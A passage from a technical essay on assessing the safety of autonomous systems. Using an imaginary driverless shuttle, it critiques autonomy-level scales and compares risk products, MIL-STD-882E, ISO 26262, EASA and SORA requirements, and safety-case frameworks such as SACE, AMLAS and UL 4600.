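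The formula also goes wrong for success rates. Gyagenda and Roth take the variance of a success rate *p* to be proportional to p(1 − p), which is the same for 2% as for 98%. Taken literally, this makes a detector that finds 2% of objects as reliable as one that finds 98%, so an assessor would have to check separately that the success rate is high enough. The measure is also easier to manipulate than they hope, because they allow manufacturers to set some of the requirements, and a manufacturer can quadruple its R by doubling the permitted error.

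The framework includes a monitor that checks the error bounds while the robot works and can trigger a fail-safe mode. Gyagenda and Roth set the limit at 5.73 standard deviations, which covers 99.999999% of errors if they follow a normal distribution, and equate this with ten dangerous failures in a billion hours. But the percentage applies to individual errors, not to hours of operation. A controller that updates 150 times a second has 540,000 chances an hour to exceed the limit. If the errors were independent, it would do so about once every 185 hours. Successive errors are usually similar, so there would be fewer separate incidents, but the stated rate still doesn't follow from the percentage.

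In a safety case, these results belong with the evidence of capability. They provide very little evidence about human involvement, because every supervised robot is at level 0, whether its supervisor can steer it or only stop it. The imaginary shuttle could go from level 0 to level 4 when its supervisor left, without any change to the machine.

### Inferring the level from behaviour

All these measures rely on information from the designers, such as the system's goals and the operator's intended role. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, objects that a system in use may act with more or less autonomy than its designers stated. The Las Vegas shuttle fits this description, since its control-centre staff had equipment for driving it remotely but could not use it in practice.

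Pittman proposes to estimate a vehicle's SAE level by observing its actions. An observer records the actions as a sequence and looks up the sequence that a human would produce. The score is the edit distance between the two, which in its simplest form is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Scores below 2 correspond to Level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to Level 2, and so on up to Level 5 for 5.0 to 5.9. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because observation cannot establish how much more autonomy a system may have.

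The method measures how differently from a person the vehicle drives, which is poor evidence of whether a person is driving it. Suppose a human driver facing a reversing truck sounds the horn, brakes and stops, while the shuttle brakes, stops and then sounds the horn. Moving the horn takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is two and the shuttle is rated Level 2. A shuttle driven remotely by someone slow to press the horn would produce the same sequence and get the same score. A driverless shuttle that copied the human order exactly would score zero and be rated Level 1.

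The distance also tends to grow with the length of the recording, and Pittman gives no rule for correcting this, so an hour of driving could easily exceed the top score of 5.9. Pittman does not test the proposal on a real system. He acknowledges that it covers only actions with a recorded human equivalent and that biased or deliberately misleading observations could distort the score.

Counting interventions is a more direct approach. Pittman's review of earlier measures includes one by Meakin, who takes the number of changes in the environment, subtracts the number of times a supervisor interacted with the system, and divides the result by the number of changes. If the shuttle meets 1,000 changes and the supervisor interacts with it five times, the score is 99.5%. Pittman looks for an alternative because an outsider, such as a soldier watching an unknown drone, has no access to these records,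 but a company writing a safety case does. A low count can mean either that the supervisor did not need to act or that he could not. In Las Vegas, a count of remote driving would have been zero because the supervisor had no means of driving remotely.

### Eight dimensions instead of one level

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single level of autonomy with scores from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, plotted on a radar chart with one spoke for each dimension. Porter and colleagues argue that the same level means different things in different industries. For example, a Level 3 car relies on a human as its fallback, while a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. They also think that people may take a low level to mean a low risk. One of their worked examples is an imaginary supplier of three driving functions.

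| Dimension | What a high score means | Emergency braking | Motorway overtaking | Crossing intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers wrote few explicit rules | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | It copes with uncertainty and change | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth of functionality | It does many kinds of task | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Depth of functionality | Its tasks have many complex steps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
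| Environmental diversity | Its surroundings contain many interacting things | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, fast or greatly | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | People seldom need to act | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence from oversight | People seldom need to watch | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The most sophisticated function has the least independence because the supplier does not yet trust it at intersections without constant monitoring. Emergency braking is the simplest function and the most independent. It brakes without waiting for the driver's approval, but the SAE scale classes it as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment.

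The scores for intersections also point to a safety problem, because the intersection function has the highest possible depth of functionality and relies on a person to check it continuously. Porter and colleagues argue that even expert users are unlikely to be able to check in real time whether a system with great depth is working correctly.

Scoring intervention and oversight separately also resolves the shuttle's ambiguous result under ALFUS. The shuttle would score 0 for independence from oversight because the supervisor watches constantly, and perhaps 4 for independence from intervention because he seldom acts. The choice of dimensions is partly a matter of judgement, and other choices are possible. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a typology of AI agents, also has eight dimensions.

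Porter and colleagues tested INSYTE with 16 researchers and practitioners, who applied it to systems such as robotaxis and medical robots. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. In the first round, 57% found the process manageable with at most some effort. After revisions, all nine participants in the second round did. The study did not establish whether two people scoring the same system would agree. When two adjacent levels both seem to fit, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk.

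Eight scores from 0 to 5 allow about 1.7 million combinations, and INSYTE has no rule for ranking them by danger. Some of its levels are also debatable. In another worked example, the most advanced version of a telephone assistant for patients can order tests and prescribe medicine. Porter and colleagues give it a 5 for independence from intervention, the level for systems that work without any human intervention, yet a clinician signs off the tests and prescriptions. If the clinician can block a wrong prescription, the score leaves out an important safeguard.

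### Who can intervene, and how quickly

The main safety objection to a single level is that it doesn't show who can intervene or how quickly. The shuttle is at SAE Level 4 whether an attendant or a remote supervisor is responsible for stopping it in an emergency. Suppose it fails to notice a pedestrian 20 metres ahead while travelling at 25 kilometres an hour, and that it takes eight metres to stop once the brakes come on. An attendant who presses the emergency stop within one second stops it after 15 metres. A remote supervisor who takes two and a half seconds, including the video delay, would need 25 metres, so the shuttle would hit the pedestrian at about 20 kilometres an hour.

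INSYTE's two dimensions of independence record how often people need to intervene and when they monitor, but not how long an intervention takes or what it can achieve. Huang and colleagues distinguish the roles of supervisor, teammate, operator, mechanic and bystander, which helps identify who would intervene. None of the scales includes a figure for how long an intervention takes, although Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 requires that the person has time to stop the action. The same objection applies to five-level scales for AI agents.

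In fairness, levels were made for classification, not for risk assessment. Sheridan and Verplank were studying how to divide work between operators and computers. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used levels to compare ways of sharing a control task, to improve the joint performance of person and machine. Porter and colleagues criticise levels but agree that they have helped people compare systems and plan development. They also quote a British minister who told Parliament in 2018 that the SAE levels were not precise enough for technical standards.

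The reply is right about where most levels came from, but people do use them to judge risk. Porter and colleagues report that some maritime bodies base their oversight on a ship's autonomy level, and some safety methods use levels to determine how much evidence a developer must supply. Huang and colleagues themselves suggested a link between ALFUS and risk, proposing for further investigation that risk rises with the gap between the autonomous capability a mission requires and what the robot has.

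An assessor can still use a level as a label, provided the safety case describes the supervision separately. For the shuttle, this means stating what the supervisor can see, which actions he can take, how long each takes from the first sign of trouble to a stationary vehicle, and how often he misses a failure. Timed trials of the remote stop measure only how long the response takes, and only if the supervisor doesn't know when the test is coming.

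## Combining autonomy with capability and severity

An assessor who knows how often the shuttle fails, and how often the person supervising it misses a failure, can combine the two into an estimate of risk. The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

risk per kilometre = h × m × u × s

Here *h* is the number of hazardous situations per kilometre, in which a wrong action could hurt someone. *m* is the share of these situations that the shuttle mishandles, *u* is the share of those errors in which nobody intervenes in time, and *s* is the share of uncorrected errors that injure someone. Evidence of capability helps estimate *m*, and evidence about supervision helps estimate *u*.

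This example assumes a much better shuttle than the one that failed every 19 days. It meets one hazardous situation every 1,000 kilometres (*h* = 0.001) and mishandles one in 10,000 of them (*m* = 0.0001). The attendant misses one error in ten (*u* = 0.1), and one uncorrected error in ten injures someone (*s* = 0.1). Multiplying these four values gives one injury per billion kilometres. The table keeps *h* and *s* fixed and varies *m* and *u*.

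| Version of the shuttle | Situations mishandled (m) | Errors nobody stops (u) | Injuries per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant aboard | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 |
| Nobody able to intervene | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 10 |
| Nobody able to intervene, software ten times better | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 |
| Attendant aboard, software ten times better | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| The same, but the attendant misses half the errors | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.5 |
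| Software only twice as good, attendant misses half the errors | 1 in 20,000 | 50% | 2.5 |

Removing the attendant raises the risk tenfold. To bring it back to one injury per billion kilometres, the engineers have to make the software ten times better or change another factor. Driving more slowly past parked cars, for instance, would probably lower both *m* and *s*.

### Why better automation can make supervision worse

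The multiplication is exact only if each share is a proportion of the cases that remain after applying the earlier factors. The attendant's miss rate, for example, must be the share of this shuttle's errors that he misses. A rate from a training exercise, or from an older version of the software, may be quite different.

One reason is that engineers tend to fix the obvious errors. Suppose that, out of 100 errors, 90 involve pedestrians in plain view and ten involve children who step out from behind parked cars. The attendant catches all 90 of the first kind and none of the second, so his catch rate is 90%. The engineers then eliminate the 90. The software now makes a tenth as many errors and the attendant is as alert as ever, but he catches none of the errors that remain, and as many people get hurt as before.

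The attendant's alertness may also decline as he sees fewer errors. If his catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, software that is ten times better only halves the risk. If the software is only twice as good, the same loss of attention raises the risk to two and a half times its original level.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this in the laboratory in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the gauges, and they had to notice when the system missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of the system's failures. When the gauges were their only task, volunteers detected failures well in both conditions.

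This supports giving a remote supervisor no other duties, but it does not provide a catch rate for the shuttle. The experiment compared constant with varying reliability and did not test whether people catch fewer errors when automation is more reliable. Its sessions lasted half an hour and contained many failures. A shuttle with the figures above, driving 100 kilometres a day, would mishandle a hazardous situation about once in 270 years. Its attendant would probably never see an error in his career, so his employer could not measure his catch rate from service records. The employer would have to stage faults, and even then could not be sure that they resembled real ones.

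In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the company's lack of measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor. One crash cannot establish a miss rate, but it shows that assigning someone to monitor the road does not guarantee that they will. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) likewise warns that operators may trust AI systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

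### MIL-STD-882E: control categories and severity

Standards mostly use the risk product in reverse. If a regulator fixes the highest tolerable risk R, the share of situations that the system may mishandle follows:

m ≤ R / (h × u × s)

If R is one injury per billion kilometres, the shuttle may mishandle at most one hazardous situation in 10,000 with the attendant aboard, and one in 100,000 if nobody can intervene. Engineers can rarely demonstrate such rates for software before it enters service, so standards instead prescribe a level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing a function needs.

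The American military standard MIL-STD-882E does this most openly. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012) assesses ordinary hazards by severity and probability, but holds that the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. For software it replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware. There are five control categories, and each combination of category and severity has a criticality index:

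| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
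| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything significant for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

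A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital or leave someone with a permanent partial disability. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, index 3 also omits the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety testing. If a programme leaves out work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. Its manager must then either fund the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the high risk.

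The software that decides when the shuttle brakes for a pedestrian has catastrophic severity, because the vehicle can kill someone even at 25 kilometres an hour. The attendant can stop the shuttle within 15 metres, so he has time to intervene in many encounters, which suggests category 2. A strict assessor might still choose category 1, because a child may step out five metres ahead. Without the attendant, the remote supervisor needs 25 metres to stop the shuttle, so the function belongs more clearly in category 1.

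The index is 1 in both cases, so the company has to do the same work whether or not the attendant is aboard, although the shuttle is ten times as dangerous without him according to the risk product. Safety improvements can also leave the index unchanged. If the company added an independent laser sensor that stopped the shuttle in 99% of the cases its main software mishandled, the function would be in category 2 and the index would still be 1. Driving the shuttle at 15 kilometres an hour would make a death less likely, but the severity would stay catastrophic because a death would still be possible.

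The attendant would make a difference only if he had another role. The poor prototype that halts before every crossing and waits for him to press a button comes close to category 3, which would lower the index to 2 and remove the need for code analysis. But category 3 requires redundant, independent mechanisms, so the prototype would need more safeguards than one attendant.

The Department of Defense states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), engineers use the results of the prescribed work to reassess the original hazard, which has its own severity and probability. This reassessment can bring the attendant's contribution back in if someone can estimate a probability that includes the software.

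*Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) again connects the categories to the risk product. A fault tree is a diagram of the failures that must coincide to cause an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails, which amounts to setting *m* to 1, and calculates the chance that every other safeguard also fails. For category 1 that chance is 1, because there are no other safeguards. For category 2 it is one in 1,000 if the safeguard is an operator, because Smith assumes that operators make errors that often. With two independent devices that each fail once in 10,000 times, it is one in 100 million.

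The shuttle attendant's miss rate of one in ten is a hundred times that of Smith's operator, and it lies in a range that Smith does not assign to either category 1 or category 2. The boundary between categories 2 and 3 is also unclear, since a category 3 function with two such devices has the same result of one in 100 million.

All these results assume that the safeguards fail independently. If 1% of the first device's failures had a cause that also disabled the second, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both would fail about once in a million times, 100 times as often as the tree predicts. The same problem affects Smith's larger example, an invented launcher that might fire by accident. With software that always fails, the estimated probability is about one in a million. When he lowers each software failure probability to one in ten, the estimate falls by a factor of more than 250,000.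 It can fall that far only if the tree multiplies several software failure probabilities together. If one misunderstood requirement caused all those failures, the benefit would be much smaller.

The Pentagon has not replaced the standard. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is still edition E, with a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a defence department briefing, reports that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, but that an edition F depended on a decision to keep and revise the current one.

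### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. It classifies each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0 for situations that are practically inconceivable to E4 for those that occur on almost every trip or take up more than a tenth of driving time.
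- Controllability runs from C0 for events that anyone can control to C3 for those in which fewer than 90% of drivers or other people involved could avoid harm. At C2 at least 90% could, and at C1 at least 99%.

The classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the most rigour. Adding the three class numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means ordinary quality management is enough.

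Adding the classes roughly multiplies the factors in the risk product, because the class scales are approximately logarithmic. Each step from E2 to E4 represents about a tenfold increase in exposure, and each step from C1 to C3 represents about a tenfold increase in the share of people who fail to avoid harm. The inputs again exclude the share of situations that the system mishandles, because the ASIL is meant to limit it.

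Suppose an electronic fault keeps the shuttle from braking for a pedestrian. A death is possible, so the severity is S3, although at 25 kilometres an hour some assessors would argue for S2. Pedestrians are present on every trip, which gives E4. If an attendant prevents 90% of the resulting collisions, the event just qualifies as C2. The three numbers add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. Without the attendant, the event is C3 and the total is 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

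| Shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian | Attendant aboard | No attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk product | 1 injury per billion km | 10 injuries per billion km |
| MIL-STD-882E | Category 2, index 1 | Category 1, index 1 |
| ISO 26262 | S3, E4, C2: ASIL C | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D |

Under ISO 26262, the attendant's departure does change the event's controllability class, but a small drop in his performance could change it too. If his catch rate slips to 89%, the event becomes C3, the same class as for an empty control room. The classes also describe what share of drivers could avoid harm, assuming they are fit to drive. That suits a driver whose hands are already on the wheel, but an attendant who has watched the shuttle brake correctly for two years may not be looking when the button is needed, even if he is able to press it.

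The classification covers only part of the shuttle's risk. A camera that works as designed but misidentifies a child in a dark coat comes under ISO 21448 instead. Within its scope, however, ISO 26262 gives engineers more detailed instructions than the military standard, MIL-STD-882. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using ISO 26262 on military systems because MIL-STD-882 gives little guidance on which specific measures suit which level of risk.

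### Aircraft and drones

Aviation regulators are still deciding how human involvement should affect the evidence they require for AI. EASA distinguishes four levels of AI. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, and at Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

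These levels alone do not set the amount of evidence, because EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the reliance that people place on the system. A software tool may need no qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces, but if people use its output in safety-related work without such a check, it needs qualification to a level that fits the risk. In the risk product, a full and independent check makes *u* very small, so the regulator can tolerate a larger *m*. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

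The rules are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be at a remote station or absent. According to a blogger's summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it also lets a system meet an assurance level one step lower if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Such a rule would credit a system for the accidents it prevents, which the other tables in this section do not count.

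For drones, many authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of regulators. The operator first assigns a ground risk class, which reflects the risk to people on the ground and depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live or gather below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this class. The operator then assigns one of four air risk classes, a to d, based on how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft.

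The two classes together give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. A drone with ground risk class 4 is at SAIL III in air risk class b and at SAIL IV in the busier airspace of class c. The SORA table in effect takes the higher of the demands from the ground and the air rather than multiplying them. Each step up in SAIL lowers the target rate for losing control of the operation tenfold, from once in ten flight hours at SAIL I to once in a million at SAIL VI. The SAIL also determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a list of objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training and design, and how strong the proof must be.

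SORA has no separate scale for autonomy. It counts a pilot who keeps the drone in sight as a way of avoiding other aircraft, and if the pilot is removed, the operator has to show that something else can do that job. Tying the pilot's role to a particular hazard has an advantage over assigning a level of autonomy, because a pilot who is good at spotting helicopters may be unable to do anything about a dead battery.

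### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

SORA sets a target rate for each level, whereas the software tables of MIL-STD-882E and ISO 26262 only prescribe work. This controls risk if more work reduces failures by roughly the right factor. The Department of Defense makes the more modest claim that its tasks increase confidence that the software will perform as specified and reduce the number of things that could contribute to a hazard. Neither establishes a failure rate, because removing faults that seldom cause trouble barely changes how often a program fails.

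The assumption is still plausible for conventional software. A reviewer who reads the code line by line can find a wrong sign or a missing unit conversion, and a program without those errors will usually fail less often. Airliner software, often cited in support, has an excellent record, but its most critical functions also tend to have experienced developers, tightly defined tasks and backup systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the record is due to the rigour of the process. MIL-STD-882E offers no way to find out. If historical data cannot establish the failure probability of a software function, they also cannot establish that functions with index 1 fail less often than those with index 3.

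The size of the effect is even less certain. When the attendant leaves the shuttle, the tolerable share of mishandled situations falls by a factor of ten. Under ISO 26262, the function moves from ASIL C to ASIL D. For random hardware faults, this lowers the target from 100 dangerous failures per billion hours to ten. The standard sets no such target for software, but recommends certain methods more strongly at higher levels. Nobody has shown that the extra methods at ASIL D make software ten times more reliable.

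The assumption holds much less well for learned components. A neural network's code mostly describes arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set in training. Two networks can have identical code even if one recognises children well and the other hardly does. Code analysis, the one task that separates index 1 from index 2, would not distinguish them. Measuring how much of the code the tests run is no more informative, because a single image can run nearly every line.

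Requirements are also a problem. A developer can specify that the shuttle must stop for pedestrians, but no one can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, which is why engineers use a learned component. EASA acknowledges that requirements may not describe the behaviour of such systems as fully as they would for conventional software. A network can also make mistakes even if every step of its development was flawless. A classifier that errs on one image in 100 may contain no fault that anyone could remove, whereas with ordinary code an engineer can hope to end the failures by finding the last fault.

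One response is to change the list of tasks. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, presents fourteen rigour tasks for AI that the US Navy's aviation command would spread over five project stages. EASA's approach, learning assurance, shifts much of the effort from checking code to checking how developers select and label data, whether the data represent the operating domain, and how the trained model performs on unseen examples. The definition of the operating domain is therefore crucial, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that developers have had no further guidance on how to write one, and proposes a format based on tables.

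Tasks of this kind suit learned components better, but there is no more evidence that completing a given number of them produces a given failure rate. Their main value may be in making measured failure rates trustworthy. A classifier that errs once in 100 or once in 1,000 images fails often enough for engineers to count its errors, which they usually cannot do with well-made conventional software. The count is a good estimate of performance on the street only if the test images follow the operational profile, the labels are correct and the developers kept those images out of the training data. Careful work on the data can establish those conditions. An assessor can then put a measured value of *m* into the risk product, at least for failure rates high enough to measure by testing, instead of inferring it from the amount of work the developers did.

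## Building the argument: SACE, UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

A safety case must explain why the evidence supports the claim that the shuttle is safe without its attendant. That evidence includes the software's failure rate, the miss rate of the person watching it, the hazard analysis and the description of the operating domain. Engineers who wrote this explanation from scratch for every vehicle would probably repeat one another's omissions, so several groups have published frameworks to help. Some supply argument diagrams with blanks to fill in, while others list the topics a case must cover or set rules for a sound step of reasoning.

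### SACE: from the top claim to the requirements

SACE, the University of York's method, deals with the parts of a safety case that autonomy changes most. Hawkins and colleagues released version 1.1 in July 2026, four years after the first issue, mainly to revise the stage on verification. Each of the method's eight stages ends with a safety case pattern, a GSN diagram that engineers complete with the details of their own system.

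The top claim, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides into claims about operation inside (G1) and outside (G7) the defined context. G1 rests on the claim that the engineers have sufficiently mitigated all hazardous scenarios. That rests in turn on the claim that the system satisfies its safe operating concept, a set of requirements on the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The engineers then divide each requirement among subsystems and components. At every level, they have to argue that the design meets the requirements and has not introduced dangerous failures.

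Black squares on the diagram mark the places where the main argument relies on something that needs its own argument. The list of hazardous scenarios has one. In the shuttle's first safety case, the completeness of that list was assumption A1, and GSN allows assumptions to be left unsupported. Under SACE the author has to support it, but the support can be thin. The pattern cites the engineers' report on their decision analysis as evidence that they analysed the decisions correctly, so the report is evidence of its own quality. Only the validation step provides a real check, and for that step Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review or further simulation.

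### Finding hazards in the shuttle's decisions

In Activity 1, engineers write down what the system does by itself and what it leaves to people. An office delivery robot, for example, may rely on a person to load its parcels safely. For the shuttle, they would write that it drives the loop by itself and that the supervisor can only order it to stop. They should also record who takes over the attendant's smaller jobs, such as checking that the doors are clear.

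Activity 6 looks for hazards in the system's decisions. For each decision, the engineers combine the true state of the surroundings, the state the system believes them to be in, and the actions open to it. They then work out what would happen in each combination. Part of the table for the shuttle's encounter with a truck might look like this:

| Truck is reversing towards the shuttle | Shuttle believes that it is | Action | Outcome |
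|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Drive on | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Collision unless the truck driver notices |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and sound the horn | Probably safe |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Collision unless the truck driver notices |
| No | Yes | Stop and sound the horn | Needless stop, in which a standing passenger may fall |
| No | No | Drive past slowly | Safe |

Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a robot in a building. Their table has a single yes-or-no state, whether an object is in the robot's path, and the worst result it lists for stopping and waiting is an obstruction. Engineers who copied that table for the Las Vegas shuttle would have missed the collision, because the shuttle detected an object and stopped. The table above shows the hazard only because it distinguishes a reversing truck from other obstacles. Activity 6 gives engineers an orderly way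 to search for hazards, but they still have to think of the right states.

The second and fourth rows lead to the same hazardous scenario, in which the shuttle is following its loop, a truck is reversing towards it, and the shuttle stops and waits. The description leaves out the shuttle's beliefs because a false belief is only one possible cause of the wrong action.

### From the vehicle to the learned component

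The engineers can derive a requirement for the safe operating concept from this scenario: when a vehicle reverses towards the stationary shuttle, the shuttle shall sound its horn at least four seconds before the vehicle would reach it. This requirement applies to the shuttle as a whole, not to a particular component. At the next level, the engineers assign part of the job to the perception software. If the software needs one second to work out that a truck is coming closer, it has to start tracking the truck at least five seconds before it would reach the shuttle. A truck reversing at 10 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres in that time, so tracking has to start when the truck is at least 14 metres away.

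SACE does not cover the development of individual components. For components that use machine learning, engineers can continue with AMLAS, York's 2021 guidance on machine learning assurance. As Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, engineers use the AMLAS patterns to argue that a learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. In six stages, they define the component's role, turn its safety requirements into measurable requirements on the model, gather data, train the model, verify it on data that the training team has not used, and check that it still performs once installed. Each stage adds claims and evidence to the argument.

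A short branch of the shuttle's case, with SACE's labels, could then run as follows:

- G0: the shuttle is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - G1: it is sufficiently safe on its loop, in daylight, on a dry or damp road.
    - G3: the engineers have mitigated every hazardous scenario, including a truck that reverses towards the shuttle.
      - G4: the shuttle satisfies its safe operating concept.
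        - G5: it sounds its horn at least four seconds before a reversing vehicle would reach it.
          - G8: track tests with a reversing truck demonstrate this.
          - G9: the perception software recognises a truck reversing from 14 metres away within one second.
            - AMLAS claim: the trained model meets its share of this requirement.
              - Evidence: an analysis of the training data, and results on separate verification data.
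        - G6: the design copes with its own dangerous failures, such as a broken horn.
  - G7: the shuttle remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

The AMLAS claim will be hard to support. The shuttle meets one reversing truck a day, so a year of driving yields 365 examples to divide between training and verification. The engineers would have to add staged or simulated trucks and then argue that these resemble the real ones.

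### Leaving the operating domain

Stage 7 of SACE develops G7 into three claims: that the system recognises when it is leaving its domain, that it has a strategy for staying safe outside it, and that it is safe while crossing the boundary.

A vehicle has difficulty recognising the boundary of its operating domain when it cannot measure the limit directly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that treats the rapid setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. The engineers also have to consider that the vehicle might recognise the boundary too late, or switch repeatedly between classifying itself as inside and outside the domain. If the rain hovers around the limit, the shuttle might stop and start every few seconds, so it may be safer if it classifies itself as outside the domain for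 some minimum time.

SACE models the crossing with four states, since the system may be inside or outside its domain and may be driving itself or not. The system should avoid driving itself outside the domain, or leave that state quickly. One way to leave that state is to hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer a car stably after taking over. In that time the shuttle would travel 240 metres, almost a quarter of its loop.

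Without an attendant, the shuttle has no one to take over, because the supervisor cannot steer it. It can stop or continue under tighter limits. For instance, if a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, Hawkins and colleagues would let it use its short-range sensors to carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. The company must choose such a strategy in advance, with little evidence of how the shuttle behaves in those conditions. The guidance acknowledges that engineers can analyse only the conditions outside the domain that they can imagine.

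### What SACE leaves out

Every activity in SACE takes place before the system enters service, although the top claim covers its entire operational life. During that time, a rain sensor may drift after two years, or a new supermarket may bring more trucks to the loop. Engineers using SACE should consider these later phases, but the operator's own safety management covers the work done in them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for the US Department of Defense, includes that work in a third phase called maintaining assurance. Under this framework, a system counts as assured only while somebody carries out the activities in that phase.

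SACE also covers only one system at a time. Engineers have to consider how the shuttle reacts to other autonomous vehicles, but the method has no extra steps for vehicles that work together. If the company ran three shuttles that shared their positions, one wrong position could cause errors in all three, and the engineers would need another method to find such hazards.

The largest omission is a definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues assume that the engineers already have an acceptable one. They illustrate the difficulty with a British Law Commission consultation on driverless cars, which offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The United Nations rules of June 2026 adopted the standard of a competent human driver, but a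 company still has to turn that into a testable threshold. Hawkins and colleagues also note that the engineers who judge the risk acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it.

### Lists of topics and ready-made templates

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2020) is less specific than SACE about how to structure the argument. It requires a safety case made of claims and gives long lists of prompts about what the case should address, which Wagner and Carlan compare to the question "Have you considered this?" The first edition was 281 pages long and did not prescribe a technology or a test, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020). A company can therefore use SACE to construct its argument and UL 4600 to look for gaps. Manufacturers also combine UL 4600 with other standards, and *Developing Safety Case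 for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes one example.

Prompts are most useful for problems that someone has already met. Anyone drawing up a list of prompts for shuttles after the Las Vegas collision would ask about vehicles that reverse into a stationary shuttle, but perhaps nobody would have asked before it. Prompts also give an assessor no way to judge whether the answers are any good.

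The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the vehicle or is expected to intervene. Under that assumption, the shuttle's case cannot rely on the supervisor's remote stop in normal driving. The claim that he can halt the shuttle in time (G4 in the first safety case) might still be true and useful, but the driving software would have to be safe enough by itself.

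The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, from the American company Edge Case Research, provides a ready-made structure for satisfying UL 4600. The company's chief technology officer, Philip Koopman, spoke for the standard when it appeared. The framework's top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operating domain. Three claims support it: the organisation is trustworthy, its engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and it deals properly with hazards found in operation. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of the argument but kept back the templates for the evidence.

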